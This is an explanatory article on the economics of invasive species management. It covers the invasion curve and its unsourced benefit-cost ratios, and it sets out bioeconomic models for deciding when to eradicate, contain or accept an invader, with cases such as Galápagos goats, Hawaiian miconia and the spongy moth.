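# The invasion curve and the economics of eradicating, containing or accepting an invader

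## What is the invasion curve, and what do its figures rest on?

The invasion curve is a diagram that managers of invasive species use to decide how to respond to an unwanted plant or animal. It plots the area the invader occupies against time, and the line is shaped like a flattened S. Each stage of the curve has a recommended response: keep the invader out, eradicate it, contain it where it is, or protect only the places that matter most. Many versions also show a rate of return on the money spent at each stage, and the rate falls as the invasion proceeds. Economists express the same idea in bioeconomic models, which combine the growth of a population with the costs of controlling it and the damage it does.

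Invasive species are those that people have moved beyond their native range and that do harm where they arrive. Egawa, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) report in *The IPBES invasion-management framework supports informed decision-making for managing biological invasions* that, of about 37,000 alien species established around the world, roughly 3,500 have substantial effects on nature or on livelihoods. They trace the invasion curve to a 1995 article on plant invasions by the ecologists Hobbs and Humphries, who plotted the invader's abundance rather than the area it occupied. A US Fish and Wildlife Service training page, *Plant Invasions*, drew on the same article for its advice to contain a population once it is spreading, and to consider restoration only for small areas of high value once it has naturalised.

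### How an invader grows, and the four responses

A typical invasion has four stages. The species arrives, perhaps in cargo or through the pet trade. It establishes itself, reproducing without help in a few places. After a lag it expands, and new populations appear quickly over a wide area. Finally it saturates the suitable habitat.

The usual formula for this path is the logistic equation, dX/dt = rX(1 − X/K). X is the invader's current area or population, r is its yearly growth rate while it is rare, and K is the carrying capacity, the largest area or population it can reach. While X is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As X approaches K, the term shrinks towards 0 and growth slows to a stop. A weed that starts on 10 hectares of a 10,000-hectare district, with r at 0.5, covers about 120 hectares after five years, 1,300 after ten, 6,400 after fifteen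 and 9,600 after twenty. It spreads fastest near year 14, when it covers half the district and adds 1,250 hectares a year.

The diagram owes its present form to the Victorian Government's *Invasive Plants and Animals Policy Framework* (2010), a policy document from the Australian state of Victoria, which defines the four responses:

- Prevention keeps a species from entering or escaping into the wild, through risk assessment, border checks and surveillance.
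- Eradication removes every individual from a defined area, seeds included.
- Containment leaves the core of the infestation in place, destroys outlying colonies and stops spread past a boundary, at a cost that may continue indefinitely.
- Asset-based protection controls the species only where it threatens something of high value, such as a threatened plant community or a cultural heritage site.

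The boundaries between these are practical. Citing a review of weed programmes, the Victorian Government says that eradication almost never succeeds once an infestation exceeds 1,000 hectares. The weed in the example would exceed that area in its tenth year. Containment, however, can be worthwhile even if it eventually fails, because delaying the spread is valuable in itself.

### Putting costs and damage in the same units

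Control costs money now and most of the damage comes later, so comparing them requires converting both to present value, which is what a future sum is worth today. Present value is the future sum divided by (1 + d)^t, where t is the number of years and d is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the worth falls. A crop loss of $1,000 twenty years away has a present value of $377 at a discount rate of 5 per cent and $554 at 3 per cent. The benefit-cost ratio is the damage avoided divided by the money spent, both in present value, so a programme that costs $1 million and averts $5 million of damage has a ratio of 5:1.

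These ratios depend heavily on their inputs. In *Resource Allocation*, Bland, Li and colleagues (2024) recommend discount rates of 5 per cent for financial assets and 3 per cent for environmental ones, and the choice of rate alone changes the value of distant damage by a large factor. They also work through a hypothetical case in which Asian green mussels turn up in Queensland ports. Surveys and an eradication attempt cost $137,500 and, if they succeed, avert $24.6 million of damage, a ratio of about 179:1. But $23.8 million of that is estimated environmental harm, which has no market price. Without it, the ratio drops to about 6:1.

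### The Victorian ratios and their references

The Victorian Government's figure plots area occupied against time, with no units on either axis. It lists "economic returns" of 1:100 for prevention, 1:25 for eradication, 1:5–10 for containment and 1:1–5 for asset-based protection. A return of 1:25 means $25 back for each dollar spent, or a benefit-cost ratio of 25:1.

The Victorian Government's document does not show where the four ratios come from. The text beside the figure refers to "analyses of biosecurity programs" without naming any. The reference list has eight entries, none of them linked to the ratios. Three concern economic returns: a model of weeds in the grains industry, an assessment of biological control, and a paper on whether risk assessments for invasive species pay for themselves. The other five are a national weeds strategy, a study of the feasibility of eradication, an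 international standard for eradication programmes, a departmental guide to land assets and a working paper on the choice of policy tools. Egawa and colleagues conclude that the ratios rest on "hypothetical supposition" in keeping with the maxim that prevention is better than cure. A later Victorian plan, the *Eastern Region Pest Animal Strategy 2020–2030*, repeats the ratios but labels them "indicative only".

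The grains model is the nearest thing to a numerical source, but its results do not fall into the same neat order. Jayasuriya and Jones, two of the three people who wrote the report on the Victorian list, described the model at a conference. *A bioeconomic model for determining the optimal response to a new weed* (2008) simulates a weed spreading across 53,824 square kilometres, equivalent to the winter cropping region of New South Wales. An infested crop loses 60 per cent of its yield. For each size of infestation, the model finds the number of days of search and control that gives the highest present value over 50 years, at a discount rate of 5 per cent and within a budget of $50 million.

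With a starting area of 100 hectares, the benefit-cost ratio ranged from 7:1 for the slowest of five weeds to 624:1 for the second fastest. With 1,000 hectares, it ranged from 31:1 to 461:1. For the three faster weeds the ratio was lower at the larger size, as the invasion curve implies, partly because the budget ran out. For the two slower weeds it was higher: 31:1 against 7:1, and 244:1 against 204:1. The slowest weed did so little damage within 50 years from a 100-hectare start that the best course was to make no effort against it at 100 or 500 hectares and begin work at 1,000. The model also starts with a weed that is already present, so it could not have supplied the 1:100 for prevention. It does support the statement for which the Victorian Government cites it, that the greatest benefits come from attacking highly invasive weeds while they are few. That support does not extend to the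 four ratios, and whether real programmes achieve returns close to them is a separate question.

The Victorian Government makes one exception to its ranking, biological control, which is the release of a natural enemy such as an insect or a fungus. It usually targets species that are already widespread, for which the figure gives a return of $1 to $5 per dollar spent. An assessment of all Australian weed biocontrol since 1903 put the return at about $23, close to the figure's value for eradication. The method suits only some species, and McFadyen reports in *Benefits from Biological Control of Weeds in Australia* that nine of the 36 programmes with economic data brought few benefits or none. Even so, the low return at the right-hand end of the curve reflects the tools available for a widespread species as well as how far it has spread, and a new tool can change that return.

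### Florida, and the addition of cost

Harvey and Mazzotti's *The Invasion Curve* (2014) adapted the diagram for South Florida and gave a local example for each stage. The puff adder, a venomous African snake common in the pet trade, illustrates prevention. The giant African land snail illustrates eradication, the Argentine tegu lizard containment, and the Burmese python and Old World climbing fern long-term management, which is the Florida name for the last stage. The diagram plots area, and Harvey and Mazzotti add that control costs rise and eradication becomes less likely as a species spreads.

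The South Florida Ecosystem Restoration Task Force, which Congress set up to coordinate the federal, state, tribal and local agencies that work on the Everglades, adopted the curve as the "organizing principle" of its *Invasive Exotic Species Strategic Action Framework* (2020). The Framework sets one strategic goal for each stage. Its version of the curve has control cost as well as area on the vertical axis, to show decision-makers that the longer they wait, the more an invasion costs to address. The Burmese python, at the late end of the curve, fits this awkwardly, because the Task Force says that even with unlimited money, agencies would not know how to reduce python numbers effectively.

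### Four different curves

Cost and area need not move together, even when they are plotted on the same axis. Area, total cost, cost per unit removed and return per dollar are four separate quantities, and a manager who infers one from another can go wrong. To illustrate, suppose that in the district from the earlier example, the weed does $100 of damage per hectare per year, clearing a hectare costs $1,000 in any year, clearance is complete and permanent, and the discount rate is 5 per cent, compounded continuously. The last column adds a fixed cost of $1 million for surveys and administration, whatever the size of the infestation.

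| Year of clearance | Area (hectares) | Total clearing cost | Cost per hectare | Return per dollar | Return per dollar with $1m fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $10,000 | $1,000 | about 1,000 | 10 |
| 5 | 120 | $120,000 | $1,000 | 108 | 12 |
| 10 | 1,290 | $1.3m | $1,000 | 13 | 7 |
| 15 | 6,440 | $6.4m | $1,000 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 9,570 | $9.6m | $1,000 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Total cost follows the same S-shaped curve as the invaded area because every hectare costs the same to clear. Return per dollar falls about five-hundredfold, entirely because later clearing prevents less future spread. Each of the first ten hectares would have spread to a thousand more if left alone, while clearing a hectare in year 20 prevents little further spread. A falling return is therefore not evidence that removal is getting harder.

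The fixed cost changes the order, so the best return now comes in year 5. Waiting until then also leaves slightly more net benefit in today's money, about $9.3 million against $9.2 million, because the weed does almost no harm in the meantime and the $1 million bill arrives later. The slow weed of Jayasuriya and Jones behaves similarly, and their control programme has a fixed cost of $1 million a year. Waiting looks good here only because the manager knows the growth rate and can be sure of finding every plant in year 5. Cost per hectare is also not constant in practice, since it tends to rise when few individuals remain. Egawa and colleagues note that the surveys needed to confirm an area is clear can add substantially to the bill.

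The Victorian ratios also give the average return on a whole programme, whereas a manager with money left over needs to know the return on the next dollar. Bland and colleagues give an example of a project that costs seven units and returns eight, an average of about 1.1:1. The first unit spent returns seven, and the other six together return only one. A manager who ranks projects by their averages would pass this one over and miss its first unit, the best purchase on the list. Similarly, the first dollars spent protecting a valuable wetland from a widespread weed could return more than the last dollars of an eradication campaign, even if the campaign has the higher average. Bland and colleagues find that ranking by average ratio is efficient only if the projects are independent and each one's benefits rise in a straight line with spending, which they expect to be rare in biosecurity.

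### Where the scheme fits badly

Fleming, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Invasive species and their impacts on agri-ecosystems*, object to the curve on ecological grounds. They point out that it is based on the assumption that damage rises in a straight line with the invader's density. For many species nobody has measured this relationship, and where people have, it is often curved. Damage may level off, so that halving a dense population makes no difference to it, or it may stay at zero until numbers pass a threshold. Wild dogs in Australia show no simple relation between their density and the livestock they kill. The shape of the relationship affects when money should be spent. A weed that closes export markets as soon as it is found does most of its harm at the far left of the curve, and Bland and colleagues warn that a planner who assumes a straight line will spend too little on it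 early. For a pest that is harmless until abundant, the same assumption leads to too much early spending.

Fleming and colleagues also doubt that the scheme suits every kind of spread. It works for species with clear ranges and slow-moving fronts, but works badly for wild dogs, migratory animals, and plants whose seeds travel on the wind or with wide-ranging animals. A fence line or a single reserve is smaller than a dog's home range, so protecting it leaves the population intact and the neighbours exposed. They expect that guarding assets alone would let such species spread further and raise the total cost. These species need to be controlled across a whole landscape, which the curve includes only at earlier stages.

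The right-hand end of the curve implies that once a species is established, spending should shrink to protecting selected assets for as long as they last. Fleming and colleagues' most radical suggestion is that it may pay better to first reduce the whole population to a density at which losses are tolerable, then contain it there at lower cost. The return on the next dollar might then be highest after suppression. If they are right, an established pest can move back along the curve. They support the idea with a hypothetical graph that uses no data, and say that it needs further investigation and that community participation may be the limiting factor. The evidence they give is therefore no stronger than the evidence for the ratios they challenge, though the $23 return on biological control shows that suppressing a widespread species can pay well.

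### The case for the picture, and the IPBES version

Much of the curve's value lies in communication, and the case for using it that way is fairly strong even without the ratios. Bland and colleagues describe how agencies without such an aid often repeat last year's budget or respond to lobbying, political pressure and the visibility of a species. Harvey and Mazzotti observe that the public typically notices an invader at the containment stage, when eradication is already unlikely. The curve helps counter this by drawing attention to the earlier years. Egawa and colleagues credit it with helping decision-makers understand what follows when an invader is left to establish and spread. The curve's shape also has some empirical support, as they cite work on herbarium records in which various invasive land plants follow the S closely.

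The most recent large revision of the curve omits these figures. It is a management diagram in the 2023 assessment of invasive species by the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses research on nature for its member governments. Egawa and colleagues, who helped develop the diagram, explain that it keeps the S-shaped line for an unmanaged invasion and adds dashed lines for the paths expected with management. For each stage, it sets out an objective, a target (a pathway of entry, a species or a site) and the actions to take. It also adds preparedness to prevention, and restoration of the damaged site to late-stage control.

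The largest change is a split into two panels, one for land and closed waters and one for the sea and connected waters. In the first, all the responses remain available in turn. In the second, larvae drift undetected and without barriers, so the options mostly disappear after the start of an invasion, and only prevention has consistent evidence of success. Eradication did work against small, early invasions by a false mussel in Darwin and an alga in California, because both were still confined to enclosed water. Attempts to eradicate crayfish in Malta and invasive mussels in North American lakes failed, probably because crews could not treat the whole connected range and the animals returned from untreated parts.

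Egawa and colleagues left out economic returns because they consider the responses too different to compare on that basis. Prevention has to cover many species that might arrive, most of which never will, while control deals with the few that have spread. Eradication is a short, intense effort followed by a search for survivors, whereas control continues for years on a limited budget. Instead of giving ratios, the IPBES assessment states only that cost-effectiveness, measured in social wellbeing, culture and biodiversity as well as money, is likely to decline as an invasion advances. Egawa and colleagues still rank prevention and preparedness first on that broad measure, but they do not quantify the gap between the stages.

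## When is it worth removing the last individual?

In the worked example above, every hectare of weed cost the same to clear. That is rare in real campaigns, because crews find the first animals or plants easily and the last ones with great difficulty. A manager who has removed 95 per cent of an invader therefore has to decide whether removing the rest is worth the money. The economists Olson and Roy built a general model of this decision in *The Economics of Controlling a Biological Invasion* (2003) and refined it in *Controlling a biological invasion* (2008).

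### The model

Time runs in steps, taken here as years. The model has six ingredients:

- y is the size of the invasion at the start of the year, in animals, tonnes or hectares.
- a is the amount the manager removes, which leaves a remainder x = y − a.
- f(x) is the size to which that remainder grows by the start of the next year.
- C(a, y) is the cost of removing a from an invasion of size y.
- D(x) is the damage the remainder does during the year.
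- δ is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar next year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent it is 1/1.05, or about 0.95.

The manager then solves V(y) = min [C(a, y) + D(x) + δV(f(x))], where V(y) is the lowest possible total cost, in present value, of an invasion of size y. The three terms are this year's removal cost, this year's damage, and the discounted future cost of the population that the remaining invaders grow into. V appears on both sides because the manager faces the same problem next year with a different starting size.

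Olson and Roy assume that a rare invader always increases, so any remnant recovers, and that growth stops at a carrying capacity. They leave out reinvasion. Removing a given number of invaders costs no more when the invader is common than when it is rare, and may cost less. They also assume that there are no fixed costs or chance events and that the manager knows the size of the invasion. Each extra unit does at least as much damage as the one before, so the model does not cover the pests Fleming and colleagues describe, whose damage levels off as they become common.

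### A test for a small invasion

Suppose first that removal costs a constant c per unit and that each unit does damage d per year. Take one unit of a very small invasion. Removing it today costs c. Leaving it for a year costs d in damage, and by then it has become f′(0) units, where f′(0) is the slope of the growth function at zero: 1.03 for an invader that grows by 3 per cent a year while rare. Removing those units next year costs f′(0)c, which is worth δf′(0)c today. Removing now is therefore cheaper than removing next year if

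c < d + δf′(0)c.

Suppose c is $1,000 and the discount rate is 5 per cent. If the invader grows at 3 per cent a year, removal next year will cost $1,030, which is worth $981 today. Waiting saves $19, so removing the unit now pays if it would do more than about $19 of damage in the year. If the invader grows at 20 per cent, removal next year will cost $1,200, which is worth $1,143 today. Whenever the invader's growth rate exceeds the discount rate, as it does here, removing it now is cheaper than removing it later, even before counting the damage.

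Olson and Roy point out that this reverses the usual advice for fisheries and forests. Rapid growth is a reason to conserve a valuable stock but to eradicate a harmful one. They also prove that if the inequality is reversed and unit cost is constant, the best policy is to ignore very small invasions and never fully eradicate a large one.

The test compares removing the invader at two different dates, but a manager can also choose not to remove it at all. All of Olson and Roy's eradication results require that control be worth doing in the first place, which they check against the discounted damage from leaving the invader alone. That damage is limited because the invader eventually runs out of room.

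Suppose a weed occupies one hectare of an islet with room for ten, spreads at 20 per cent a year and does $2 of damage per hectare per year. By the test, clearing it now for $1,000 is better than clearing it later, but never clearing it is cheaper still. Even if the weed filled the islet tomorrow, it would do only $20 of damage a year, and $20 a year for ever is worth $420 today. On a plain with room for 10,000 hectares of the weed, the same hectare left alone would lead to damage worth roughly $40,000 today, so clearing it for $1,000 would be worthwhile.

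### The size at which eradication stops paying

With constant unit costs, an invasion can also be too large to be worth eradicating. Clearing an advanced invasion prevents less further spread, so it can cost more than the damage it avoids. Cacho (2005), in *Invasive Species in Aquatic Ecosystems*, calculated the size at which the two are equal, using a version of Olson and Roy's approach with logistic spread over 100 hectares and a discount rate of 6 per cent. He calls this size the switching point. The manager should eradicate invasions below it and let larger ones run their course. In his main example the switching point is 55 hectares, and the manager clears anything smaller within eight years.

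The table gives some of his switching points in hectares. The slow invader fills the area within 50 years and the fast one within 20. A value of 0 means eradication never pays, and 100 means it always does.

| Damage per hectare per year | Slow, $160 per hectare to clear | Fast, $160 | Slow, $240 | Fast, $240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 17 |
| $5 | 32 | 36 | 0 | 23 |
| $7.50 | 59 | 50 | 32 | 36 |
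| $10 | 85 | 62 | 50 | 45 |
| $15 | 100 | 87 | 85 | 62 |

Higher damage raises the switching point and higher clearing costs lower it. The effect of speed depends on the damage. The fast invader is worth eradicating at sizes where the slow one is not when damage is low, but the order reverses when damage is high. Cacho concludes that a fast invader discovered late is less worth fighting than a slow one.

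The idea of a switching point is sounder than these values, which do not quite follow from Cacho's printed equations. With a clearing cost of $160 and damage of $4, he reports a switching point of zero. But under those equations without their random disturbance, clearing everything in the first year is better than never acting for invasions of up to about 34 hectares. His campaigns also take up to eight years, although nothing in the equations prevents a manager from finishing in one. A limit on yearly removal would explain the reversal at high damage, since a fast invader regrows more between seasons. If crews could clear the whole area at once, faster spread would always strengthen the case for eradication.

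Cacho also suggests a practical use that holds despite these doubts. Damage to a reef or a forest is hard to price, so a manager can instead use the size of the invasion to calculate the minimum damage that would justify eradication. By his figures, a fast invader found at 50 hectares, with a clearing cost of $160, must do at least $7.50 of damage per hectare per year for eradication to be worthwhile. The manager then only needs to decide whether the true figure is higher.

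### What the last ones cost

The cost of removing each individual seldom stays constant as the population nears zero. According to a 1998 review by Myers and colleagues, cited by Olson and Roy, removing the last 1 to 10 per cent of an invasion may cost as much as removing the first 90 to 99 per cent.

*Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011) reports measured costs for removing goats from Santiago Island. Hunters removed 79,579 goats in four and a half years for $6.1 million. The last 1,000 took a year and a half and $2 million, or about $2,000 a goat, compared with an average of $52 for the rest. The final few cost more than $10,000 each. The last 1.3 per cent of goats therefore cost about half as much as the first 98.7 per cent, an imbalance similar to the one Myers and colleagues give, though somewhat smaller.

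On Raoul Island in New Zealand, the last five goats cost $10,000 each, and hunters spent 1,000 days on the last one. Bomford and O'Brien (2020), in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, use the case to show why the end of a campaign is so hard. The work took 12 years, long enough for the survivors to learn to avoid hunters and dogs. The vegetation grew back, which gave the goats cover and more food, and their birth rate doubled. Hunters then had to remove twice the proportion each year just to keep the population falling. Eradication requires removing animals faster than they are replaced at every density, but populations often grow fastest at low density, when removal is slowest. After culling, feral goat populations in Australia can grow by 75 per cent a year and feral pig populations by 86 per cent.

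A rough calculation for Santiago shows how close the decision can be. If the hunters had stopped at 1,000 goats and held the herd there, 75 per cent annual growth would have required them to shoot 750 a year. At $100 each, the upper end of what most of the goats cost to remove, that is $75,000 a year, or $1.5 million in present value at a 5 per cent discount rate. Finishing the eradication cost $2 million. Holding would therefore have been cheaper on removal costs alone, but finishing would have been the better choice if each goat did more than $25 of damage a year, which is a low threshold on an island with rare endemic plants.

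Better methods can lower the cost further. On Isabela, the next large island, hunters in helicopters used about 700 "Judas" goats, radio-collared animals that seek out other goats and so reveal them. Carrion and colleagues put the cost at $9 per hectare, against $110 on Santiago, where hunters worked mostly on foot. The Isabela figure is slightly too low for a fair comparison, because a few goats remained in the south of the island and the cost of removing them was still to come.

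Rising unit costs also change the test. Olson and Roy show that when the manager removes part of the invasion this year and part of it next year, the best amount satisfies

C<sub>a</sub> = D<sub>x</sub> + δ(C<sub>a</sub>′ + C<sub>y</sub>′)f′(x).

C<sub>a</sub> is the cost of removing one more unit this year (the marginal cost), and D<sub>x</sub> is the damage that unit would do. The primes on the two costs in brackets mark next year's values. The new term, C<sub>y</sub>′, is the change in next year's removal cost when the invasion is one unit larger. It is negative because a larger invasion is easier to find, and this reduces the benefit of removing more now. Growth above the discount rate is therefore no longer enough to justify eradication. It can be best to leave some of the invader in place at every invasion size, however fast it multiplies at first.

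### Waiting, cycles and medium-sized invasions

If removal gets much cheaper per unit as the population grows, the best policy in the model can be to do nothing for several years, cut the population back hard, and then let it grow again. This contradicts the invasion curve. Olson and Roy suggest that this result may explain why some agencies alternate between inaction and bursts of control.

Suppose a weed doubles every year, nobody can reach the last ten plants, and removing a plant costs $1,000 divided by the number present at the start of the season. A manager who cuts 20 plants back to 10 every year pays $50 a plant, or $1,500 over three years. One who waits until there are 80 pays $12.50 a plant, or $875 for the 70 removed. The extra plants do damage in the meantime, but ignoring discounting, waiting is still cheaper if each plant does less than about $16 of damage a year.

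Olson and Roy also prove that it can be worth eradicating small and large invasions but not medium-sized ones, though they give no real example. A small invasion requires little removal. A large one may be so cheap to remove per unit that a single campaign can clear it completely. A medium-sized one requires more removal than a small one but has too few individuals to bring the unit cost down that far.

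Both results depend on what sets the price. In the illustration, the manager who starts with 80 plants pays the bulk rate for all 70 removed, including the last. If the price instead depended on how many plants were still standing, a manager cutting 80 plants to 10 would pay the same high prices from 20 down as one who started at 20. Over three years the two managers would each spend about $2,000, and waiting would gain only the interest on postponed spending. With prices of this kind, Olson and Roy's theorem guarantees a best policy without cycles, and a best policy that eradicates a large invasion will also eradicate a smaller one.

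The bulk rate is plausible where crews spray or bait a whole area at once, but it fits hunting badly. The Santiago campaign started with nearly 80,000 goats, and that did not make the last ones cheap to remove. Where people have to track animals down one by one, cycles and the gap in the middle are probably rare.

### Miconia in Hawaii

Rising search costs can make it best to keep the population small instead of eradicating it. Gardeners brought miconia, a Central American tree, to Hawaii. In Tahiti, where it started from a single specimen in 1937, it now covers about two-thirds of the main island and shades out native forest.

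Burnett, Kaiser and colleagues (2006), in *Prevention, Eradication, and Containment of Invasive Species*, modelled a population of about 436,000 trees across Hawaii, growing at 30 per cent a year towards a limit of 100 million. Each tree does an estimated $3.77 of damage a year, about half of which reflects what households would pay to save native birds from extinction. Treating a tree costs $13.39. Finding it costs $1 billion divided by n<sup>1.66</sup>, where n is the number of trees left. Finding and treating a tree therefore costs about $14 when 436,000 are left, $48 when 31,000 are left and more than $10,000 when 1,000 are left.

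At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the cheapest course is to cut the population to 31,295 trees and hold it there. The cut costs $6.27 million upfront. Holding the population at that level costs $449,245 a year, and the remaining trees cause $117,982 a year in damage. The total is $36 million in present value. Cutting the population further would raise the yearly cost. A population of 1,000 produces only 300 new trees a year, but finding and treating them would cost about $3 million.

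Burnett and colleagues compare this with two other budgets. Spending $2 million a year would keep the trees near their current number, at a total cost of $190 million. The actual budget of about $1 million a year would let them spread almost to their limit, at a total cost of $12.4 billion. The comparison with $2 million a year is more useful, because the $12.4 billion figure assumes the state would never raise its budget as the forest disappeared and so overstates what the better plan would save.

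The result also depends on assuming an exponent above 1. The search cost then rises so steeply that removing the last tree is infinitely expensive, and no damage estimate could make eradication worthwhile. Burnett and colleagues accept this as realistic because seeds survive in the soil for perhaps ten years and seedlings grow in remote places. But their budget figures come from crews working among thousands of trees, so they are weak evidence of what removing the last hundred would cost.

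Kaiser, Burnett and Roumasset, in *Control of Invasive Species*, show how much this matters by treating each island separately:

| Island | Current trees | Best number, original search costs | Best number, cheaper final search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kauai | 1,540 | 9,171 | 0 |
| Oahu | 6,890 | 5,495 | 0 |
| Maui | 111,050 | 8,901 | 0 |
| Hawaii | 315,000 | 39,937 | 0 |

In the original version, finding the last tree means searching the whole habitat at $1,000 an acre. In the cheaper version, the search costs $1 an acre, as if crews knew which thousandth of the habitat to search, and the cost rises less steeply as trees become scarce. This changes the advice for Kauai from letting the trees multiply sixfold to killing every one. Kaiser and colleagues think the cheaper version is unlikely because wind and birds carry the seeds. Even so, the choice between these policies depends on the cost of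 finding the last trees, which nobody has measured.

The case for large cuts on Maui and Hawaii is much firmer. It holds under both sets of search costs, and when Kaiser and colleagues assume that sparse trees do little harm. On Maui, the best plan costs $17 million in present value, against $74 million for holding the population at its current size. On Oahu, the two options cost $10.4 million and $10.5 million, so the exact target hardly matters there.

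### Populations that die out unaided

All these calculations assume that a remnant population recovers, but some remnants do not. In a very sparse population, individuals may lose the protection of a group or fail to find mates, so each one does worse as numbers fall. Ecologists call this the Allee effect. When it is strong, a population that falls below a certain size has more deaths than births and dies out.

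Boucekkine, Ruan and Sahlin (2026), in *Multilateral governance of invasive alien species management*, add the Allee effect to the logistic equation by multiplying growth by (x − A)/K, where A is the threshold. If A is 100, a population of 120 grows and one of 80 declines. This contradicts Olson and Roy's assumption that a rare invader always increases. Under that assumption, any remnant regrows, so crews must find every individual or control the population indefinitely, at continuing cost. With the Allee effect, crews can stop once the population is below the threshold and let the remainder die out. If Santiago's goats had had a threshold of 1,000, the hunters could have avoided spending the last $2 million.

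The threshold also makes delay more costly. Boucekkine and colleagues find that an invader that control could have driven to extinction can, during a delay, grow too numerous for that to work. They direct this warning at the European Union, which requires strong evidence of harm before it lists a species for control and so may wait until the cheap option is gone.

*Population ecology of insect invasions and their management* describes two ways managers can use the effect: they can push numbers below the threshold, or they can raise the threshold, for example by making mates harder to find. In *ASCENT*, a computer simulation of a population on the island of Príncipe, groups that began with fewer than about 300 individuals died out and larger ones recovered. The threshold is unknown for most real pests, and Bomford and O'Brien warn that a single fertile pair may sometimes be enough for recovery.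 Removing a few more individuals than necessary wastes less money than stopping too early, which loses much of what the campaign has cost, although at $10,000 each the extra removals add up.

Successful invaders are also likely to have low thresholds, since they had to establish themselves from a few arrivals. One example is the stoat, which preys on native birds in New Zealand. A female is pregnant for most of the year and can found a population alone, with a litter of up to 13. In *Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?*, Anderson, Gillingham and colleagues (2025) simulated 6 to 12 stoats left on an island of 208 square kilometres after trapping, and added scented decoys to distract them from potential mates. Even under favourable conditions, the decoys raised the chance of eradication only modestly. The threshold appeared only at very low densities,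 so trappers would still have to catch almost every stoat before the Allee effect could help them with the rest.

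## When does containment beat eradication?

The models above describe an invasion by a single number, such as 1,000 goats or 436,000 trees, and leave out where the invader is. When a weed or insect fills one region and is advancing into the next, a manager can contain it by working only along its edge. The cost of containment depends mainly on the length of that edge, while the cost of eradication depends on the area inside it. Area grows faster than edge length, so containment becomes relatively cheaper as an infestation expands.

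Much of the later work on this choice builds on *Bioeconomics of managing the spread of exotic pest species with barrier zones* (Sharov and Liebhold, 1998). In its model, the manager chooses how fast the invasion front moves. The speed can range from the invader's natural rate down to zero, or be negative, meaning the front retreats.

### The best speed for a front

Take a strip of land one kilometre wide and endlessly long. The invader occupies one end, and its front moves along the strip at v kilometres a year. Holding the front to that speed costs C(v) a year, and every square kilometre behind it suffers damage of D a year. After t years the front has taken vt square kilometres, so the damage on newly invaded land is Dvt a year. If the discount rate is α, compounded continuously, the present value of all costs is

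C(v)/α + Dv/α².

The first term is the control bill, which is the same every year, and the second is the damage, which keeps growing. The total is lowest where

dC/dv = −D/α.

D/α is the present value of damage to one square kilometre forever. If crews reduce the front's advance by one kilometre in one year, the front stays one kilometre further back than it would have been, and the strip has one square kilometre less infested land from then on. It is therefore worth slowing the front until a further reduction of one kilometre a year would add D/α to the yearly cost of control.

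Whether that means doing nothing, slowing the front or pushing it back depends on how steeply C rises. Suppose an invader naturally advances 21 kilometres a year and D/α is $9,500. The table gives three invented cost curves, each with a starting price for slowing the front and a rate at which that price rises.

| Price of the first slowing, per km/year | Rise in price for each further km/year | Slowing worth paying for | Best speed |
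|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $500 | none | 21 km/year |
| $2,000 | $500 | 15 km/year | 6 km/year |
| $500 | $375 | 24 km/year | −3 km/year |

In the top row, even the first reduction in the front's speed costs more than it is worth. In the bottom row, slowing the front is still cheap at the point where it stops, so the manager goes on to drive it back.

The rule works only if each further reduction in speed costs more than the one before, which makes C convex. If each cost less than the one before, the same equation would give a speed more expensive than those near it. Sharov and Liebhold call C concave, but the condition they state makes it convex.

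### Slowing or eradicating the spongy moth

Sharov and Liebhold applied the model to the spongy moth, then called the gypsy moth, whose caterpillars strip the leaves from oaks and about 300 other kinds of tree and shrub. Coleman and Liebhold (2023), in *Slow the Spread*, trace the American population to insects that an amateur entomologist accidentally released near Boston in 1868 or 1869. Females of this strain cannot fly, but they lay eggs on vehicles and household goods as well as trees, so people carry the moth well ahead of its main front. There it founds small colonies that grow and merge. In a barrier zone, crews slow the front by finding and destroying these colonies before they merge.

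The inputs were a natural speed of 21 kilometres a year, damage of $380 per square kilometre per year and an eradication cost of $31,000 per square kilometre. The best speed is 3.43 kilometres a year at a discount rate of 4 per cent and 4.08 at 10 per cent. The higher rate cuts D/α, the annual damage divided by the discount rate, from $9,500 to $3,800, but the best speed hardly changes because the cost of slowing climbs very steeply at these speeds. At 4 per cent, the damage estimate would have to fall from $380 to $152 to change the best speed by the same amount, so an error in that estimate would matter just as little. If the cost curve is right, the advice to slow the moth by about four-fifths is fairly secure.

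Eradication is a separate low point in total cost, so Sharov and Liebhold compare it with slowing the spread at the best rate. For a round colony of moths, eradication is cheaper only below a radius of 195 kilometres at a discount rate of 4 per cent, or 45 kilometres at 10 per cent. The larger circle covers 119,000 square kilometres, about the area of Pennsylvania, and would cost $3.7 billion to clear. The smaller one covers 6,400 square kilometres and would cost $197 million.

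These limits exist because clearing a square kilometre of the moth costs $31,000 but prevents at most $9,500 of damage to that land. Preventing spread has to justify the rest of the cost, and a small colony has much more room to grow in proportion to its size. When the front advances by 3.43 kilometres, the area of a colony with a radius of 10 kilometres grows by 80 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent for a colony with a radius of 195 kilometres. The higher discount rate lowers the limit because it reduces the present value of preventing future spread.

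In the model, the best strategy generally shifts from eradicating the invader to slowing its spread to doing nothing as the infested area grows, the damage per square kilometre falls or the discount rate rises. This order matches the invasion curve, but the model gives little support to strict containment, which means holding the invader where it is.

### Why the front should seldom stand still

Sharov and Liebhold find that stopping the spread is not optimal unless there is a natural barrier. On a uniform strip, a speed of zero is best only if the marginal cost of slowing equals D/α at that speed. If the marginal cost there is lower, the manager should push the front back, and if it is higher, the manager should let the front advance slowly. Around a round colony, there is a further reason not to stop, because each kilometre of retreat shortens the front by about six kilometres. A manager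 who can afford to hold the front in place for ever will therefore find it cheaper and cheaper to push it inwards.

A bottleneck gives managers a reason to hold an invader's front at that point. Suppose two plains, each 500 kilometres wide, meet at an isthmus 100 kilometres across. A barrier across the isthmus needs a fifth as many crews as one across either plain, and moving it in either direction would make it longer.

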